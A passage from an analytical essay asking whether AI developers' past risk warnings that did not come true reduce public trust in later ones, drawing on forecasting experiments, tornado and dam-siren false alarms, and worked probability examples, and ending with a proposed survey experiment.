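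Those participants saw the stated probability, but most people will learn of a developer's warning of a 10% risk from a headline, which may omit the number. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a fable posted online, urges listeners to ask how likely a danger is now instead of dismissing anyone whose last warning didn't come true. That is good advice, but listeners can't follow it if they never heard the 5%.

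A better record may not earn a warner much more trust if people doubt the warner's honesty. *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) starts from a model in which people judge an adviser's competence by the quality of past advice, and the adviser's motives by how far the adviser seems to share their values. If the model is right, people who think a developer cares mainly about profit could still distrust it even if all its warnings had come true.

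### The laboratory effect, tornado deaths and relief

In the British forecasting experiment, Hembach-Stunden and colleagues told participants that the outcome of one season did not affect the next. Over the first nine seasons, the accurate group's offers stayed about level, while those of the group with many false alarms fell gradually as the failures accumulated. People who hear AI warnings rarely see such a quick series of clear outcomes, so the effect on them could be smaller than 8%. It could also be larger, because people may doubt the honesty as well as the accuracy of a company with something to sell when its warning fails. Nobody has measured which influence is stronger. The direction of the effect is a safer guess than its size, since it depends only on people learning something from failures they notice.

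Even an effect of exactly 8% would have different consequences for AI. If 8% fewer households take shelter, 8% fewer are protected, but the main precautions against AI are laws and rules, which pass or fail as a whole. In a simple majority vote, an 8% fall in support would defeat a proposal that started at 52%, by taking it to 48%, but not one that started at 86%, which would still have 79%. For some decisions, the opinion of one minister or a few legislators matters more than the overall level of support.

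The tornado result is even harder to transfer. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter could calculate a FAR for each area because every tornado warning expires within about an hour. Most AI warnings are still open, so any FAR for them depends on which ones the person counting treats as closed. Tornado experts are also sometimes surer of the effect than the evidence allows. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes the Birmingham meteorologist James Spann, who has "no doubt" that a high FAR killed people in 2011, when almost 80% of local warnings were false. He may be right, but a high FAR and many deaths in the same city do not show why people failed to shelter.

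The people Lim and colleagues surveyed described relief when a tornado warning ends and the house is still standing. AI warnings have no clear end. Nobody announced that the danger from GPT-2 was over, and most people who worried about it probably stopped thinking about it. The survey in Kyushu suggested that relief might help to protect trust after a false alarm. If it does, AI developers cannot count on that protection.

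### When the warner owns the danger

Unlike a weather service, an AI developer makes the system it warns about, and usually sells it too. The closest comparison among ordinary hazards is a dam. Seattle owns the Tolt dams, upstream of the small town of Carnation, and runs the sirens that would tell residents to flee if a dam failed. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a July morning in 2020 when the siren sounded and no flood came. After further alarms, one resident said that next time she would wait to find out whether it was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore". Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found nobody coming.

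If the site was empty after the first alarm too, earlier false alarms cannot be the whole explanation. The case also differs from AI because Seattle gains nothing when its siren goes off by mistake, so residents can be angry about faulty equipment without suspecting that the alarm was advertising. People may also ask why the owner of a hazard doesn't remove it. Seattle can answer that the reservoir supplies about a third of the area's water. A developer that calls its own product a threat to humanity and keeps building it needs a stronger answer. People who don't accept its answer may decide that the developer is insincere, which gives them a reason to worry less, or that it is reckless, which does not.

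### Several companies, one reputation

Residents of Carnation know whose siren they heard, but people who hear an AI warning may attribute it only to "the AI people", whether it comes from OpenAI, Anthropic, someone who has just resigned from one of them, or a campaigner who has never worked for either.

Whether listeners judge companies separately or as a group makes a large difference to how much they should trust each one. Suppose five companies have each issued two warnings of unrelated events, giving each event a 10% chance, and none of the events has happened. A listener who started with a 50% belief that each company's warnings were genuine, and who judges each company separately, should now put that probability at 45%. A listener who started with the same belief but treats the companies as a single source has seen ten warnings fail to come true and should put it at 26%. A sixth company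 that has never issued a warning would start at 50% with the first listener and at 26% with the second.

Judging one AI company's warnings by another's false alarms is partly reasonable. If two companies rely on the same theory or the same people, one company's false alarm is evidence about the other's next warning. But listeners can also count a single false alarm many times. If ten companies all give a 10% chance of the same cyberattack in the same year and it doesn't happen, that should count as one false alarm and lower belief in the warnings only from 50% to 47%.

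Public health evidence on how widely distrust spreads is mixed. Swiss trust in seven of eight institutions fell after the 2009 pandemic, which looks like distrust spreading across institutions, while parents in Sydney seem to have limited their doubts to flu vaccines. AI companies may be especially likely to be distrusted as a group because critics' suspicions apply equally well to all of them. Alexander lists three suspected motives: making their products sound powerful, distracting people from present harms, and bringing in rules that shut out smaller rivals.

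Pooling also mixes claims of very different strength. Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, has spoken of a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Hubinger's figure was 10%. Years of safe use of very advanced AI should count far more heavily against Kokotajlo's estimate than Hubinger's, but a listener who remembers only that "they said we would all die" will discount all three equally.

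### Who pays for the precaution

A person who disobeys a tornado warning usually bears the risk and avoids the inconvenience of taking shelter. With AI, the risk and the inconvenience of precautions often fall on different people, so their responses to a warning are weaker evidence of what they believe. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf?*, a blog post by Katja Grace, points out that if a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a needless alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth raising to stop one attack. A commenter on the post objected that the shepherd and the neighbours have different things to gain and lose. The shepherd might gain from calling for help at any chance above 1%, while the neighbours, who lose a morning's work and own none of the sheep, might need a chance above 10%. If the chance is 5%, an honest shepherd should call for help even though well-informed neighbours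 should stay where they are.

Someone waiting for a drug that AI might help discover could likewise fully believe a developer's warning and still oppose a delay. The reverse is probably more common. Most voters see few drawbacks to a safety standard, so they may support it even if they think the warning is exaggerated. The large majorities for regulation in American polls are therefore poor evidence that people believe the developers.

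### When each system is more dangerous than the last

The biggest difference between AI and the other hazards is that the hazard from AI changes. In the flood example, the risk behind every warning was the same, so each false alarm was fair evidence about the next warning. New AI models can usually do more than old ones, so the safety of an old model is weaker evidence that a new one is safe.

Suppose a developer's successive systems carry risks of 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of causing a disaster, and the developer states each risk correctly. The chance that none of the four causes a disaster is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92, or about 86%. If the risk doubles again, the fifth system carries a 16% risk, which is more than the four earlier risks added together. A listener should therefore expect to hear four warnings without a disaster before a much more dangerous fifth release.

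A listener who started out 50% confident that the warnings were genuine, as opposed to empty, should be 46% confident after the four quiet releases. But her estimate of the chance of disaster should rise almost fifteenfold, from 0.5% for the first system (half of 1%) to about 7.4% for the fifth (46% of 16%). If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk exceeds 4%, she was right to do nothing about the first four systems and should act on the fifth. The resident in the flood example, who had the same cost–loss ratio but faced a constant risk, acted on the early warnings and stopped after four false alarms.

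One objection is that a warner can always say this time is different. A developer that claims a 16% risk for every new system, and explains after each harmless release that the real danger begins with the next one, should lose much more credibility. A listener who starts with 50% confidence in the developer should have 33% after four such failures and 15% after ten. Listeners should therefore judge each warning by the probability the developer gave for that system beforehand, and ignore any lower figure it offers afterwards.

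A developer that commits itself in advance to a rising schedule cannot postpone the test for long. If the risk kept doubling, the sixth system would carry a 32% risk and the seventh 64%. The doubling would have to stop there, because the eighth system's risk would be 128%. The chance of seven quiet releases in a row would be only 18%, and they would also leave the listener at 15%.

Over the first few releases, however, the record provides almost no evidence about whether the risk is rising. Four quiet releases are 86% likely if the risk starts at 1% and doubles each time, and 96% likely if it stays at 1%. Someone who initially thought the two patterns equally likely should still give doubling a 47% chance. So the record of the first four systems can neither refute nor support a developer's claim that the risk is rising. If the developer would make that claim whatever it had found, the claim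 isn't evidence either, and listeners need evidence from another source.

### Evidence that the risk is rising

The simplest such evidence is a fixed test that outsiders repeat on each new model, such as the AI Security Institute's simulated company network. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack on this network more often than the first version did, but each made only ten attempts, so chance could easily explain the difference. The later version also solved a simulation that no earlier model had solved, which is stronger evidence.

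A test of ability still measures only part of the risk, which also depends on who uses the model and how well people defend themselves. A better measure would add a count of incidents, kept by the hospitals, banks and other organisations that suffer them. The count would have to allow for how much people use AI, because twice as many users may have twice as many accidents even if no system has become more dangerous. If models did better on the tests each year while serious incidents per hour of use stayed flat, that would somewhat weaken the claim that risk is rising, though less so for a rare catastrophe, which the count might never capture.

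Developers could also say in advance which results would change their minds. The officials of 1976 never decided what would make them reconsider mass vaccination, and critics faulted them for it. Before testing a new model, a company could register with an outside body which scores would lead it to call the model more dangerous than the last one and which would lead it to call the model less dangerous. If a company has never published a reassuring result under such a rule, listeners have little reason to be impressed by an alarming one.

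Expert opinion is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. *Beyond fire alarms*, an online essay, counts surveys of AI researchers as evidence that does not depend on any one person. The 2024 survey that Alexander cites found widespread concern about extinction. In another survey, reported in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, compared with 11% for malicious use. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can think extinction 10% likely and still worry more about crimes that people are already committing. Neither survey included a question about whether the newest system is more dangerous than the one before. The researchers also read the companies' announcements, so their opinions are not fully independent of what the companies say.

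### The cost of keeping quiet

A developer that fears a reputation for false alarms may decide not to warn. Caviola and his colleagues found signs of this reluctance in ordinary people and in experts. In one study, 397 Americans imagined they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to warn society averaged 5.25 if they could stay anonymous and 4.56 if everyone would know who they were. In another, 500 AI researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely catastrophe than for warning of a likely but smaller harm, even though the experimenters had described both as equally important to prepare for.

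These were imagined warnings by individuals, and a company has other reasons to speak or stay silent, including the attention a warning brings. It also cannot warn anonymously about a model that nobody else has. Its employees are more like the people in the studies, and Grace suspects that some who see real risks already keep quiet to preserve the credibility of the next warning. *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, by the philosopher Huw Price, similarly argues that scientists may face disapproval as doomsayers for raising a catastrophic risk, even though wrongly dismissing one would be extremely harmful.

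In the example of the doubling risk, suppose the developer says nothing about the first four systems and warns only about the fifth. A listener who has heard no failed warnings gives that warning 50% credence instead of 46%, and so puts the risk at 8% instead of 7.4%. For that small increase, the developer has accepted a 14% chance that one of the first four systems would cause a disaster without any warning.

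The case for staying silent looks stronger if listeners hear every "could" as "almost certainly will". If they take each of the four early warnings to mean a 90% chance of harm, and all four releases pass without harm, they will hardly believe the fifth warning. But the developer can state the probability, which has much smaller drawbacks than leaving people unwarned. Tornado forecasters, whose warnings gave no probabilities, seem to have chosen to warn less after 2011, and more tornadoes then came without a warning.

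### What a disaster would change

A visible disaster could undo much of the damage from false alarms. In the British experiment, missed events raised people's offers for protection. But after a warning, these people's offers rose less steeply with the stated probability than other groups' offers did, so they tended to overpay when the danger was modest. After an AI disaster, the public might likewise react to a weak warning almost as strongly as to a grave one.

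The lesson people drew would depend on the disaster. If an AI system blacked out a large city, people would probably take warnings about power grids more seriously, but perhaps not warnings about biological weapons. If the system came from a company that had never warned anyone, people might blame the lack of warning. If the company had warned loudly and released the system anyway, they might believe its next warning but trust the company even less.

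People can also come to take a danger seriously without a disaster. *Beyond fire alarms* argues that worrying about climate change, the ozone hole or nuclear weapons did not become acceptable at any single moment. Concern about those dangers grew through many partial signs, and concern about AI could grow the same way despite some failed predictions.

### An experiment that would settle the most

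The main uncertainty is whether a record of apparent false alarms makes people discount an AI developer's next warning. An experiment could test that directly, but it would need a comparison group, which one recent survey lacked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports answers from 89 people who attended a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe loss of control, if AI development went on unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. But they had chosen to attend, they answered the same questions twice in one visit, and we don't know how a similar group would have answered after a talk on something else. Among people new to the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered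 them. The experts may have heard too many warnings, or they may have already made up their minds.

In a better design, every participant would read the same warning about the same invented AI system, with three details assigned at random:

- **The record.** Half would learn that the source had issued four earlier warnings and that no harm had followed. The other half would learn nothing about earlier warnings.
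- **The stake.** The source would be either the company that sells the system or a public testing institute with nothing to sell.
- **The probability.** The warning would say either that the system "could" cause a disaster or that there is a 10% chance it will.

Participants would then estimate the chance of a disaster and say how much they would give up for a precaution. The precaution could be, for example, a six-month delay for outside tests that added a stated sum to their household bills. To make the cost real, the researchers could let participants donate part of their payment to an organisation that tests AI systems. The study must ask about both belief and support, because people may doubt the warning and still want the tests.

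If the bad record hurt the company and the institute equally, the problem would mostly be competence. If it hurt only the company, people would be treating failed warnings as evidence of a sales pitch, and better forecasting would not help much. If it did little harm to warnings that stated a 10% chance but a lot to warnings that said "could", developers could limit the damage by stating probabilities. Another group could be told that the four failed warnings came from a rival company, to test how far people hold one company's record against another. A further group could read that independent tests had found each system more capable than the last, to test whether outside evidence of a growing hazard makes the old failures matter less.

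The experiment would need about 785 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one in the British experiment (0.2 standard deviations). It would need about 3,100 to detect that the record hurt the company by 0.2 standard deviations more than it hurt the institute, and about 12,600 if the difference were half that size. An online survey can reach that many people.

The experiment would still measure only how people respond when they know about the record. Participants would read about four failures in a minute, while the public hears of them over years and forgets most of them. The researchers could ask a separate sample, who had been shown nothing, which AI warnings they remember and how those turned out. If hardly anyone can name one, past failures would have little influence on the general public even if the experiment found a strong effect, though they could still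 matter among the officials and journalists who remember them.
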